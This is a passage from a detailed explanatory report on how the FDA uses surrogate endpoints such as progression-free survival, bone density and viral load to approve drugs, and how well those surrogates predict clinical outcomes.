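| C | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| E | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The covariance of the two effects is 0.010, and their variances are 0.025 and 0.00485. The trial-level R² is therefore 0.010² ÷ (0.025 × 0.00485), or about 0.82. On a graph, the five trials would lie close to a straight line. A trial like CAST, where the surrogate improved and deaths rose, would lie far from that line and could sharply lower R². This calculation ignores the random error in each trial's estimates, which real analyses have to allow for.

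The method's main strength is that α and β both come from comparisons between randomised groups, so a hidden factor that makes some patients do badly on both measurements cannot create a false treatment effect on either. A high R² shows that the treatment effect on the surrogate has predicted the effect on the outcome in the trials so far, but it does not prove that the surrogate causes the outcome.

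### Two results in breast cancer

A surrogate can do very well on one level and fail on the other, as pathological complete response (no tumour left at surgery) does in breast cancer. Buyse and colleagues discuss an analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients who received drugs before surgery. The clinical endpoint was event-free survival, roughly the time until the cancer progresses or returns, or the patient dies. Patients with a complete response had these events at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.51).

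Yet the trial-level R² was only 0.03 (confidence interval 0 to 0.25). Treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably prevent more relapses. Although a patient with a complete response has a better outlook than average, a company can't conclude from a higher response rate that its drug will keep more patients free of cancer.

Toxicity and confounding could both produce this pattern, but Buyse and colleagues think that arguably the most important explanation is that doctors change the treatment when they see the surrogate. Suppose 30% of patients have a complete response on the old drug and 50% on the new one, and that 10% of patients with a complete response relapse, compared with 30% of the rest. The new drug would reduce relapses from 24% to 20%. Now suppose doctors give more aggressive treatment after surgery to everyone without a complete response, which halves their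 risk of relapse to 15%. Relapses fall to 13.5% on the old drug and 12.5% on the new one. Complete response still predicts which patients will do well, but the new drug's advantage has shrunk from 4 percentage points to 1.

The finding caused a long argument. Critics objected that 12 trials were too few, that the treatments differed greatly from trial to trial, and that the analysis mixed molecular subtypes of breast cancer. These are reasonable grounds for more trials, and the relationship might be stronger within one subtype. Some critics also concluded that the individual-level result was enough to accept complete response as a surrogate. It isn't enough, because it would look the same whether or not better response rates led to fewer relapses.

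The FDA accepts complete response for accelerated approval but not for regular approval. Buyse and colleagues call this position statistically ambiguous, since nobody has shown trial-level surrogacy. They consider it tenable for doctors, who can use the response to choose the next treatment.

Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, did much better in early breast cancer with high levels of HER2. In the eight trials that Buyse and colleagues used to estimate the time saved, its individual-level correlation with overall survival was 0.90 and the trial-level R² was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00). The R² excludes one outlying trial, which matters when there are so few. The trials also all tested drugs against HER2, so the result may not extend to other kinds of treatment. Still, even the lower end of the interval is far above the 0.03 for complete response. Disease-free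 survival has the advantage of being closer to overall survival, since a death without a relapse counts as an event on both measures.

Similar analyses support relapse-based endpoints after surgery for colon cancer, stomach cancer and melanoma, and the time until cancer spreads in localised prostate cancer. In advanced cancer, however, tumour response and progression-free survival have failed as surrogates for overall survival in most of the solid tumours that researchers have tested with individual patient data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA conducted for cancer drugs, only one of which found a strong correlation with overall survival.

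### How a surrogate loses its validity

Advanced colorectal cancer seemed to be an exception until a larger analysis found a much weaker association between progression-free and overall survival. The earlier analysis, of 10 trials with 1,744 patients, found a trial-level R² of 0.98 (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.00). The later one, of 22 trials with 16,762 patients, found an R² of 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68). The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

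During the earlier trials, doctors had little besides fluorouracil-based treatments to offer patients whose cancer had grown. Once they had more effective drugs, a patient's survival depended more on what happened after progression. Suppose patients live for an average of 6 months before progression and 6 months after it, and a new drug adds 3 months to the first period. Average survival rises from 12 months to 15. If later treatments extend the second period to 18 months, the same 3-month gain raises average survival from 24 months to 27. The hazard ratio, roughly estimated from the averages, is then 0.89 instead of 0.80. By the approximation for trial size, investigators would need about 2,260 deaths instead of 630 to detect the benefit.

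Patients in different trials receive different treatments after progression, and control patients sometimes receive the new drug. Two drugs that delay progression equally can therefore have quite different effects on survival, which lowers R². If later treatments diluted every drug's effect on survival equally, its effect on progression would still predict its effect on survival, but with a shallower slope. Newer drugs may also affect survival in ways that older ones did not.

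Defenders of progression-free survival can fairly reply that some of these drugs did prolong life, as the invented drug did by 3 months, and that later treatments made the gain harder to see. In other cases, control patients who receive an effective drug after progression may live just as long as patients who took it earlier. Researchers cannot tell the two cases apart from data on progression.

A surrogate therefore needs rechecking whenever treatment changes, and people may keep citing old results long after the conditions that produced them have changed. The Institute for Progress wrote in December 2025 that progression-free survival is highly predictive of overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer, which is consistent with the 0.98 figure but not the 0.46 figure.

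### The surrogate threshold effect

To work out how much a company's drug has to improve the surrogate, statisticians calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant effect on the clinical endpoint. Even a high R² does not provide this figure.

In the five invented trials, the best-fitting line makes the effect on survival 0.4 times the effect on progression. The trials do not lie exactly on the line, so any prediction for a new drug has a margin of error. With 95% prediction limits, this is about 0.12 in the middle of the range. The predicted survival effect has to exceed the margin:

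0.4 × α > 0.12, so α > 0.30

An α of 0.30 corresponds to a hazard ratio of e^(−0.30), or about 0.74, so a drug would have to reduce the rate of progression or death by at least 26% before anyone could predict that it prolongs life.

Suppose a new drug has a progression hazard ratio of 0.80, which could be highly statistically significant in a large trial. The predicted hazard ratio for death is 0.91, but the prediction limits run from 0.81 to 1.03, so the drug may not improve survival. With a progression hazard ratio of 0.70, the predicted hazard ratio for death is 0.87, and the limits run from 0.77 to 0.98, just below 1.

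If the earlier trials had been more scattered and the margin had been 0.24, the new drug would have needed a progression hazard ratio below 0.55, which few drugs achieve. The new trial also has random error, so a cautious regulator would want the whole confidence interval for progression, not just the central estimate, to lie below the threshold.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues heard something similar when they interviewed drug companies, insurers, patient groups and regulatory experts about which accelerated approvals later succeed. The interviewees considered a large effect on the surrogate a good sign and a small one a bad sign.

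### Bone density, from fluoride to qualification

Bone density shows what validating a surrogate involves when conditions are nearly ideal. Doctors have measured it routinely since the 1980s, and almost every osteoporosis trial recorded both density and fractures. It had also failed notoriously as a surrogate in the sodium fluoride trial.

According to the Institute for Progress, researchers kept bone density as a candidate surrogate because fluoride differs from nearly all other osteoporosis drugs. Fluoride alters bone mineral, while the others act on the cells that break bone down or build it up, so the density they add comes with normal or better bone structure. Researchers therefore had reason to expect bone density to be a valid surrogate when testing those drugs, but they still had to demonstrate it.

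In 2013 an international group of academics started the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint (SABRE). According to the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research's announcement *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025), the group collected data from 52 randomised trials that about 15 companies had run with 160,000 patients.

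*Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 22 of the placebo-controlled trials. For each trial, the researchers calculated how much more the hip's bone density rose on the drug than on placebo, and how far the drug reduced fractures. They then fitted a line through the trials, giving more weight to the more precise results. After two years of treatment, the R² was 0.73 for fractures of the spine seen on X-rays and 0.71 for fractures that caused symptoms, with confidence intervals from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Density changes after one year predicted fractures less well, with R² values of 0.59 and 0.46.

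The surrogate threshold effect at two years was 1.43% for the spinal fractures and 2.04% for the others. So a new drug would have to raise hip density by at least about 2 percentage points more than placebo before researchers could predict a reduction in both types of fracture. The spinal threshold is rather uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.31% to 2.46%.

Vilaca and colleagues also checked whether the relationship holds for drugs that work differently. Most of the trials tested drugs that slow the breakdown of bone. Two other drugs had two-year data, and the results for both fell on the line. Romosozumab, which also builds bone, raised bone density by about 6% in a year, and its results were within the prediction limits. These findings are encouraging, but a handful of trials cannot establish that the relationship will hold for the next drug with a new mechanism.

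Even a good surrogate can miss a drug's harms, as happened with odanacatib, one of the drugs on the line. Merck tested it in more than 16,000 women in a 12-year programme. It prevented fractures, as its effect on bone density would have predicted, but Merck abandoned it because a later analysis found more strokes. A trial of several hundred women with bone density as its endpoint would probably have missed the increase in strokes.

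The FDA (2025) qualified bone density as a surrogate endpoint on 19 December 2025. Sponsors may use the percentage change in total hip density over 24 months, in place of fractures, in late-stage trials for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, stresses that the evidence concerns differences between groups. It does not establish that a woman whose density rises on treatment is less likely to break a bone than one whose density doesn't. By contrast, complete response in breast cancer predicts how individual patients will do but not whether a drug will help. Kawaguchi also warns that a drug that prevents fractures in an entirely new way may need further evidence.

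### Who pays for validation

SABRE took twelve years, although it ran no new trials. Much of the early work was finding the data. Old trials had changed hands when companies merged or sold drugs, and each transfer required its own legal agreement. The group had assembled and analysed the data by 2018, when it sent its first formal letter to the FDA, and the qualification process took seven more years. ASBMR (2023) announced the full submission in November 2023. In March 2024, the FDA promised a ruling within ten months (ASBMR, 2024), but the ruling took 21.

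The whole SABRE project cost about $2 million, partly funded by small grants, including support from the National Dairy Council. A single late-stage trial with fractures as its endpoint often costs more than $500 million and typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants for three to five years or longer. The Institute for Progress cites estimates that a bone density trial would need only 500 to 1,000 patients and could cost less than $100 million. The duration it cites, under 18 months, seems too optimistic because the FDA qualified the change in bone density over 24 months. Even so, the savings from one such trial would be many times what SABRE cost.

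Companies provided most of the $2 million but gave the project low priority. A validated surrogate is what economists call a public good. Once the FDA has qualified it, any competitor can use it, and the company that paid for the work has no patent on the result. By the time the FDA decides, that company may have left the field. Academics have little reason to do this work instead, because universities and journals reward discovering new biomarkers more than slowly checking old ones.

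Bone density is the only surrogate endpoint to have completed the FDA's qualification programme, which Congress established in 2016. The Institute for Progress found four others under way at the end of 2025. Two had private sponsors, and both concerned liver stiffness. Each sponsor owned the technology for measuring it, and so stood to profit if other companies had to use it.

Sponsors can also avoid the programme by negotiating with the FDA over each drug. In July 2025, the FDA allowed Entera Bio to use bone density in its main trial, five months before qualifying the measurement. A company whose drug is already on sale has even less reason to test its surrogate, because the study might show that the surrogate predicts no benefit, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

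### The FDA's list of accepted surrogates

Since 2018 the FDA has published a table of surrogates that have supported or could support approvals. The table has more than 200 entries. It does not include the strength of the evidence for each, but drug developers use it as a guide when they design trials.

Joshua Wallach of Emory University led an audit of part of this table, *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024). His team took 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer and searched the literature up to March 2023 for meta-analyses that compared treatment effects on the surrogate with treatment effects on a clinical outcome. They found none for 22 of the surrogates (59%). Of the other 15, only 3 had consistently strong associations.

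In MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals*, a news article for doctors, Wallach said his team had looked for meta-analyses because the FDA had described them as the minimum. FDA officials have since described a broader standard, saying they also consider biological mechanisms, laboratory models, population studies and the agency's own analyses of patient data, some of which outsiders cannot see. So a surrogate without a published meta-analysis may still be a good one, but doctors and patients cannot check, and similar biological reasoning supported the drugs in CAST. The 12 surrogates that had been studied without consistently strong results are a more direct reason for concern.

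The Institute for Progress argues that the FDA has its priorities backwards because it scrutinizes new surrogates for years but rarely re-examines old ones. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that the FDA publish the evidence for every surrogate on its list, review the list each year and remove surrogates that fail. It also wants public agencies such as the National Institutes of Health to pay for the studies, which would address the lack of commercial incentive.

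### The look-back of October 2025

In October 2025, George Tidmarsh, then director of the FDA's centre for drug evaluation, told a meeting of patient advocates that the agency would review past accelerated approvals and compare the surrogates with the clinical outcomes, in cancer and other diseases. BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh's biomarker comments, in his own words* (2025) reports that he also asked companies to avoid confirmatory trials in which control patients can cross over to the new drug, because crossover can obscure an effect on survival.

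Such a review could be unusually valuable, because the FDA holds trial data that SABRE's researchers had to spend years requesting from companies. But Tidmarsh resigned within days, during an investigation into his personal conduct (Goldberg, 2025, *CDER Director Tidmarsh quits amid inspector general probe*). The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and the former head of its biologics centre, Vinay Prasad, had also left by June 2026, according to *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden.

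It is unclear what became of the look-back. FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025* does not list it among the subjects that the agency's coordinating council discussed at its three meetings that year. This is only weak evidence that the review did not happen, since the council may have held most of its meetings before the announcement, and staff elsewhere in the agency could have carried out the review.

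In April 2026 Kaltenboeck and colleagues were still urging the FDA to evaluate surrogates systematically. They also proposed that the agency state in advance how large a clinical benefit it expects from a given change in the surrogate, and publish a report whenever a confirmatory trial fails to show one. Confidentiality rules limit what the FDA can disclose about such trials, so Congress would probably have to change the law first.

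## How did the FDA come to approve so many drugs on surrogates?

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 first required American drug companies to prove that their drugs worked, but did not specify which endpoints they had to use. According to *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026), a 1906 law had required little more than accurate labels, and a 1938 law added proof of safety. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the industry's prices and marketing in 1959, but his bill made little progress until 1962, when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress passed the amendments that October, requiring "adequate and well-controlled" studies to show that a drug had the effect its label claimed. The FDA usually took that requirement to mean at least two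 trials.

Under this wording, a company that claimed only that its drug lowered blood pressure needed to measure only blood pressure. The FDA approved drugs for cholesterol, blood sugar and irregular heartbeats in much the same way, including the drugs that later proved deadly in CAST. It at first approved cancer drugs for shrinking tumours. In the early 1980s its advisers persuaded it to ask for evidence of longer survival or relief of symptoms instead, because shrinking a tumour did not always make up for the treatment's toxicity. The FDA returned to tumour measurements in the 1990s, partly reversing that change about ten years after making it.

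### AIDS and the 1992 rule

American doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and for six years they had no drug against the virus that causes it. The FDA approved the first, zidovudine, in March 1987 on evidence that it improved survival. In a trial of 282 patients, 19 on placebo had died by the time investigators stopped the trial, compared with 1 on the drug. AIDS was so lethal that investigators could compare deaths within months, even in a small trial. But once an effective drug existed, they could hardly go on giving placebos to patients this ill, and comparing two active drugs takes more patients and more time.

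ACT UP, a protest group that formed in New York in the same month, wanted the next drugs sooner. In October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand access to experimental drugs before trials had finished. Drug companies and the White House also wanted quicker approvals, though they cared more about regulation than about AIDS. Vice President George Bush and then his successor, Dan Quayle, led White House campaigns against burdensome federal rules.

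In October 1991 the FDA approved a second HIV drug, didanosine, mainly because it raised CD4 counts. In April 1992 the agency proposed a general rule for approving drugs on surrogate endpoints, and in June it approved zalcitabine under the proposed terms. It issued the final rule that December. The AIDS epidemic had prompted the rule, but it covered any serious or life-threatening disease.

Not all the activists wanted approvals on less evidence. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members had founded, urged the FDA to insist on a large trial before approving saquinavir, the first of a new class of HIV drugs. Patients already had several approved drugs, and nobody knew how best to use them. Other AIDS groups objected strongly to any delay, and in December 1995 the FDA approved saquinavir on surrogates.

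### From CD4 counts to viral load

The early HIV approvals relied on a poor surrogate, the CD4 count. The count is a good guide to how ill a patient is, since most of the infections that define AIDS occur when it falls below about 200 cells per microlitre of blood. But it was unreliable for judging whether a drug worked, both in the Concorde trial and in the 16 trials that Fleming and DeMets compared. Zidovudine on its own raised the count modestly for some months, until resistant virus took over. A small, temporary rise could occur without lasting benefit, and the count did not measure how well the surviving cells worked or the drug's other effects on the patient.

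Viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood, is closer to the cause of the disease than the CD4 count is. When the virus becomes resistant to a drug, the viral load rises again before the patient falls ill. In 1996 John Mellors and colleagues published results from 180 infected men followed for about ten years. Of the quarter with the most virus at the start, 62% developed AIDS within five years, compared with 8% of the quarter with the least. Viral load predicted the men's outcomes better than their CD4 counts did.

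This was only individual-level surrogacy, which CD4 counts had too. The more important evidence came from trials of drug combinations. In one trial, 1,156 patients took two older drugs, with or without the new drug indinavir. Indinavir suppressed the virus much further, and 6% of the patients who took it developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of the others. In 1997 the FDA and its advisers reviewed trials with more than 5,000 patients and found that larger and longer-lasting falls in viral load were associated with less disease. The FDA then began to accept 24 weeks of viral suppression for accelerated approval and 48 weeks for regular approval. Viral load had gone from a reasonably likely surrogate to a validated one about five years after the rule. Annual deaths from AIDS in the United States fell by more than half between 1995 and 1997, as the combinations came into use.

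HIV suited the 1992 rule unusually well. Almost everyone with AIDS died of it, and the existing drugs worked only briefly, so patients had little to lose by trying a new one. Deaths also came quickly enough for investigators to check the surrogate against them, and the indinavir trial ended after a median follow-up of only 38 weeks. A publicly funded network of hospitals could already run such trials, and better drugs arrived so fast that a mistaken approval would not have mattered for long.

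Cancer drugs now receive 85% of accelerated approvals, according to Fortune (2024). Some advanced cancers kill quickly and have few treatments, as AIDS did in the 1990s, but the comparison does not fit slower cancers.

### User fees and three laws

Companies had complained for years that Americans waited longer than Europeans for new drugs, and the FDA lacked the staff to review applications faster. In October 1992, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay fees to the FDA and the agency commits to deadlines in return. The original goals, phased in over five years, were to decide 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of the others within twelve. The fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

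The FDA depends on money from the industry it regulates, which critics see as a conflict of interest. However, a company pays the application fee whatever the FDA decides, and the FDA can meet its deadline by rejecting a drug as well as by approving it. Deadlines may still affect some decisions. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, a finding the FDA disputed. But the act did not direct the FDA to accept surrogates, which can save years where a review deadline saves months.

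The act probably mattered more through its renewals. It expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the new terms with the industry before Congress votes. Congress has to renew the act or the FDA will lose reviewers, so companies and patient groups try to attach other changes to it. The laws of 1997 and 2012 both renewed it.

In 1997 the industry had the support of a Republican Congress that wanted to reform the FDA. The law it passed that year gave the agency explicit authority to approve "fast track" drugs on surrogates that were reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, and confirmed that a single trial with supporting evidence could be enough to show that a drug works. The 2012 law told the FDA to consider how rare a disease is, and whether other treatments exist, when it judges a surrogate. It also created the breakthrough therapy designation, which Friends of Cancer Research,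 a patient advocacy group, had proposed. If early results suggest that a drug is much better than existing treatments, FDA staff help the company plan faster trials.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, though not a renewal, attracted heavy lobbying from drug companies, patient groups and universities, which stood to gain research money from it. It set up the programme for qualifying surrogates and required the FDA to publish its list of them. While the bill was before the Senate, Pharmalot reported critics' fears that it would lower standards by widening the use of surrogates. None of these laws did much to make companies finish their confirmatory trials, a problem Congress took up in 2022.

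### How much the evidence changed

In *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues (2020) reviewed the FDA's files on 273 new drugs for 339 indications. For each pivotal trial, meaning one the FDA mainly relied on, they recorded whether the main endpoint was a clinical endpoint, a rating scale for symptoms or a surrogate. They also separated out orphan indications, which are mostly diseases with no more than 200,000 patients in the United States.

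| | 1995–97 | 2005–07 | 2015–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal trials with a surrogate endpoint | 48.3% | 60.3% | 59.3% |
| Indications approved on surrogates alone | 39.5% | 50.8% | 45.3% |
| Orphan indications approved on surrogates alone | 18.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% |
| Other indications approved on surrogates alone | 41.6% | 50.0% | 35.3% |

The top row is the share of trials, though people often quote it as the share of approvals, as McIntyre (2024) does in *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* The second row is the share of approvals that rested on surrogates alone, so it excludes a drug if any of its pivotal trials had no surrogate endpoint. That share rose by about six percentage points between the first period and the last, which could easily be chance.

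Clinical endpoints declined more sharply, from 44% of pivotal trials to 23%. Nearly half of that decline corresponds to a rise in symptom scales, which at least record how patients feel. These figures start in 1995, when accelerated approval already existed and companies were bringing out one HIV drug after another on surrogates, so they cannot show what changed in 1992. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* cites a different count, in which 49% of pivotal trials between 2002 and 2012 used surrogates, so the 60% for 2005–07 may be too high.

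Other changes in the evidence are clearer. The share of indications with at least two pivotal trials fell from 81% to 53%, and the share that relied only on trials without a control group rose from 4% to 17%. But the median trial size grew from 277 patients to 467, and the median duration from 11 weeks to 24.

Narayan and colleagues tracked the number of trials supporting each new drug up to 2024, and from 2017 onwards the most common number was one. The mean fell from 3.4 in 2016 to 1.4 in 2024, when 69% of new drugs were supported by a single study. In *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017*, Kaplan, Koong and Irvin (2023) found that 19 of that year's 46 new drugs were supported by one trial. The decline looks steeper than it probably was, because the FDA approved only 22 new drugs in 2016, an unusually low number. When a drug's only trial measures a surrogate rather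 than an outcome such as survival, the FDA is relying on an indirect result that nobody has repeated.

### Regular approval of cancer drugs on surrogates

The change of endpoint is much clearer in cancer. Shkabari and colleagues found that survival was the main endpoint for 40% of approvals in 2006–10 and 19% in 2021–25. Over the same period, the share based on response rate rose from 10% to 43%, while the share based on progression-free survival fell from 37% to 33%. Al-Faruque reports that the share of approvals based on a single group of patients rose from 13% to 37%. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* describes a similar change for cancers of the digestive system. Survival was the main endpoint in 11 of 17 earlier trials and 19 of 50 later ones, while response rate was the main endpoint in none of the earlier trials and 14 of the later ones.

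Accelerated approval accounts for only some of the approvals based on surrogates. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* reports that between 2009 and 2014 the FDA approved drugs for 55 cancer indications based on response rate or progression-free survival. Of these, 25 were accelerated approvals and 30 were regular. Researchers had compared treatment effects across trials for only 15 of the 30 regular approvals, and the surrogate correlated strongly with survival in only 3 of those.

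Shkabari and colleagues object that regular approval on a surrogate removes the "safety net" of confirmatory trials. Of the 385 approvals they studied, 231 extended a drug already on sale to a new indication. This gives the FDA some reason to be less strict, because it already knows the drug's common side effects and has seen it work in another group of patients. But a drug that prolongs life in one cancer may not do so in another.

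Precedent also influences which surrogates the FDA accepts. Chen, Haslam and Prasad (2020), in *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*, give the example of mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. The FDA accepted response rate as the basis for approving bortezomib in 2006. It then accepted the same measurement for two drugs in 2013 and another in 2017. Once the FDA has approved one company's drug on a surrogate, it would find it awkward to ask a competitor for survival data, even if the first approval was a close decision.

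### What a long trial costs a company

Companies have a strong financial reason to prefer surrogates. They usually patent a drug before testing it in people, and a patent lasts 20 years from filing, so each year of trials costs them a year of sales without competition. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, set out the effect in a simple model. If a company is no more impatient than society as a whole, its patent covers this share of a drug's useful life:

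share covered = 1 − δ^(20 − t)

Here t is the number of years from patent to approval. The weight δ, which is below 1, makes each year count for less than the year before, because people prefer benefits sooner and because a better drug may come along.

Budish and colleagues describe two prostate cancer trials that show how much t can vary. A trial in men whose cancer had spread took 3 years, and a trial in men with localised cancer took 18. If companies had patented both treatments when the trials began, and δ were 0.9, the patents would have covered 83% of the first treatment's useful life and 19% of the second's. In practice, American law narrows this gap by extending some drug patents and giving new drugs a few years of separate protection. A company paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

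To test whether this is typical, they matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival data for 201 groups of patients, defined by type and stage of cancer. Groups had about 9% fewer trials for every 10 percentage points by which their five-year survival rate was higher. Nearly 12,000 trials were for metastatic cancers, about 6,000 for localised cancers, and only about 500 for preventing cancer.

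Late-stage cancers might attract more trials for other reasons, such as easier science or more desperate patients. Budish and colleagues therefore looked separately at leukaemias and lymphomas, where the FDA has long accepted blood-cell and bone-marrow measurements as evidence that a drug works. In their sample of approvals, 92% of the drugs for these blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with 53% of the others. Surrogates keep trials short even when patients survive for years, so if long trials deter investment, good survival should discourage companies less from studying blood cancers. Blood cancers with better survival had more trials, whereas other cancers with better survival had fewer. At the same survival rate, blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers, or roughly 60–80% more after adjusting for market size.

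Patients with the most lethal cancers die so soon that a surrogate saves little time. Among these cancers, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials, so blood cancers do not seem to be easier to study in general. Slower blood cancers could still have some scientific advantage that this comparison would miss. The estimate that each year cut from development raises investment by 7–23% comes from the same data.

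Long trials could also be unattractive simply because everyone prefers quick results. To test this, Budish and colleagues compared public and private funding. Where five-year survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, and privately funded trials fell by a further 4.4%. The registry named no sponsor for about half of all trials, so this comparison is less reliable. Still, the six drugs the FDA had approved to prevent cancer fit the pattern, since four relied on surrogates and two on publicly funded trials. The data cannot show how much of the extra drop in private trials comes from patents and how much from companies' impatience.

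Heidi Williams says in Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds* that she and her colleagues support surrogates only where mainstream medicine has accepted them. Their rough estimate of the life-years lost to long trials also depends on blood-cancer surrogates that doctors trust.

The finding also makes the approval statistics harder to interpret. If companies move their research towards diseases that have surrogates, the share of approvals based on surrogates will rise even if the FDA doesn't change its standards.

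### Did pressure cause the shift?

*Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care* blames commercial pressure, arguing that companies fund most cancer trials and design them to get drugs onto the market, and that American and European regulators lowered their standards by accepting unvalidated surrogates. Companies had the motive, and they lobbied for the laws. But if fees and lobbying had made the FDA lenient in general, the evidence for ordinary drugs should have weakened too, and Zhang and colleagues' data do not show that. Among indications that used no special programme, such as fast track or accelerated approval, 30% were approved on surrogates alone in both the first period and the last. The median number of patients behind each of these approvals more than doubled, from 805 to 1,740. Companies were already paying user fees in 1995, though, so the data cannot show what approvals would have looked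 like without them.

The special programmes did grow, from 26% to 59% of the indications with complete data. If surrogate-only approvals had stayed at their mid-1990s rates of 66% inside the programmes and 30% outside, this growth would have raised the overall share of surrogate-only approvals from 39.5% to about 51%, more than the 45.3% that Zhang and colleagues observed. Congress's instructions could therefore account for the whole rise. But Congress gave those instructions after companies and patient groups had asked for them, so pressure may still have contributed, though any such pressure seems to have worked mainly through legislation. Accelerated approval itself grew little, from 11% to 17% of new drugs, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues still describe its drugs as a small minority. It also cannot explain the regular approvals of cancer drugs on surrogates, which the FDA grants at its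 own discretion.

Orphan indications, which are for rare diseases, made up 2 of the 49 surrogate-only approvals in 1995–97 and 24 of the 48 in 2015–17. Among all other indications, the share approved on surrogates alone fell. When a disease has only a few thousand patients, a trial large enough to count deaths may be impossible. But companies have some control over what counts as rare, because a drug aimed at one mutation can turn part of a common cancer into a separate, rare disease. Zhang and colleagues note that some of these uses may not meet the usual idea of an unmet need. Since many orphan drugs also went through the special programmes, and there were only 11 orphan indications in 1995–97, the data cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of Congress's instructions.

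Targeted drugs also help explain the trend in cancer. Chemotherapy fell from 40% of cancer approvals in 2006–10 to 4% in 2021–25, while the share of targeted drugs and immunotherapies grew. If a drug shrinks most tumours in patients with a certain mutation, even a small trial without a control group can look convincing.

Better biology is a good explanation in HIV and in chronic myeloid leukaemia, where, McIntyre points out, the FDA regards the disappearance of abnormal cells and genetic markers as a valid predictor of survival. But it does not appear to be the main explanation, because in cancer as a whole the surrogates that spread fastest were not the ones that predict outcomes best. Response rate became the most common surrogate behind cancer approvals, although Shkabari and colleagues say it correlates with survival even less well than progression-free survival does.

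Patients' influence is the hardest to isolate, because patients and companies usually ask for the same thing. In 2023 Peter Marks, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, overruled reviewers who had planned to reject Elevidys, a gene therapy for boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The agency approved it for four- and five-year-olds because the drug raised the level of a protein that might protect their muscles. Families had campaigned for the drug, its manufacturer wanted it approved, and Marks found the science persuasive, so an outsider cannot tell which mattered most.

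Researchers could learn more from the meetings at which companies propose endpoints to the FDA, often years before applying for approval. A shift by companies from proposing survival to proposing surrogates would suggest that their own incentives had played a part, whereas if they had always proposed surrogates and the FDA had gradually stopped refusing, that would suggest the agency had changed. The FDA releases some minutes of these meetings, but mostly for drugs it later approved.

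## Why was aducanumab approved, and did removing amyloid help patients?

Biogen applied for regular approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug it sold as Aduhelm, on the basis of patients' symptoms. The FDA considered the application on those terms for nine months, then took three weeks to switch to accelerated approval, because the drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Outsiders rarely learn who first proposed the surrogate behind an approval. This account comes from *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, whose staff investigated for 18 months and reviewed more than 500,000 pages from Biogen and the FDA.

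### The amyloid hypothesis

In Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid beta collect in the brain, often decades before symptoms. A second protein, tau, later forms tangles inside nerve cells, and the cells die. The amyloid hypothesis is that amyloid starts this sequence. Much of the support for it is genetic. In some families, a single inherited mutation causes the disease, and the genes involved control how the body makes amyloid beta.

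To measure amyloid plaques, doctors inject a radioactive tracer that sticks to them, then take a positron emission tomography (PET) scan. Researchers often report the result in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is the average for people without plaques and 100 the average for patients with mild to moderate Alzheimer's dementia.

Even if amyloid starts the disease, removing it may not help people who are already ill, because the plaques may already have done their damage. Chen, Hutchison and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Biogen, argue for the surrogate in *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*. But they also explain that amyloid builds up early and levels off years before patients lose their memory and independence. Tau tangles follow the decline more closely.

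The first antibodies against amyloid, such as solanezumab and bapineuzumab, did not help patients, but they also removed little or no plaque, so their failure was weak evidence against the amyloid hypothesis. Aducanumab looked more promising in an early trial called PRIME, which *Public Policy Should Foster Alzheimer's Treatment Availability* describes. Patients on the two highest doses had nearly normal amyloid levels after a year. Those on the highest dose also declined less than the placebo group on two of four clinical tests, although Biogen's trial was too small to measure this reliably.

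### EMERGE and ENGAGE

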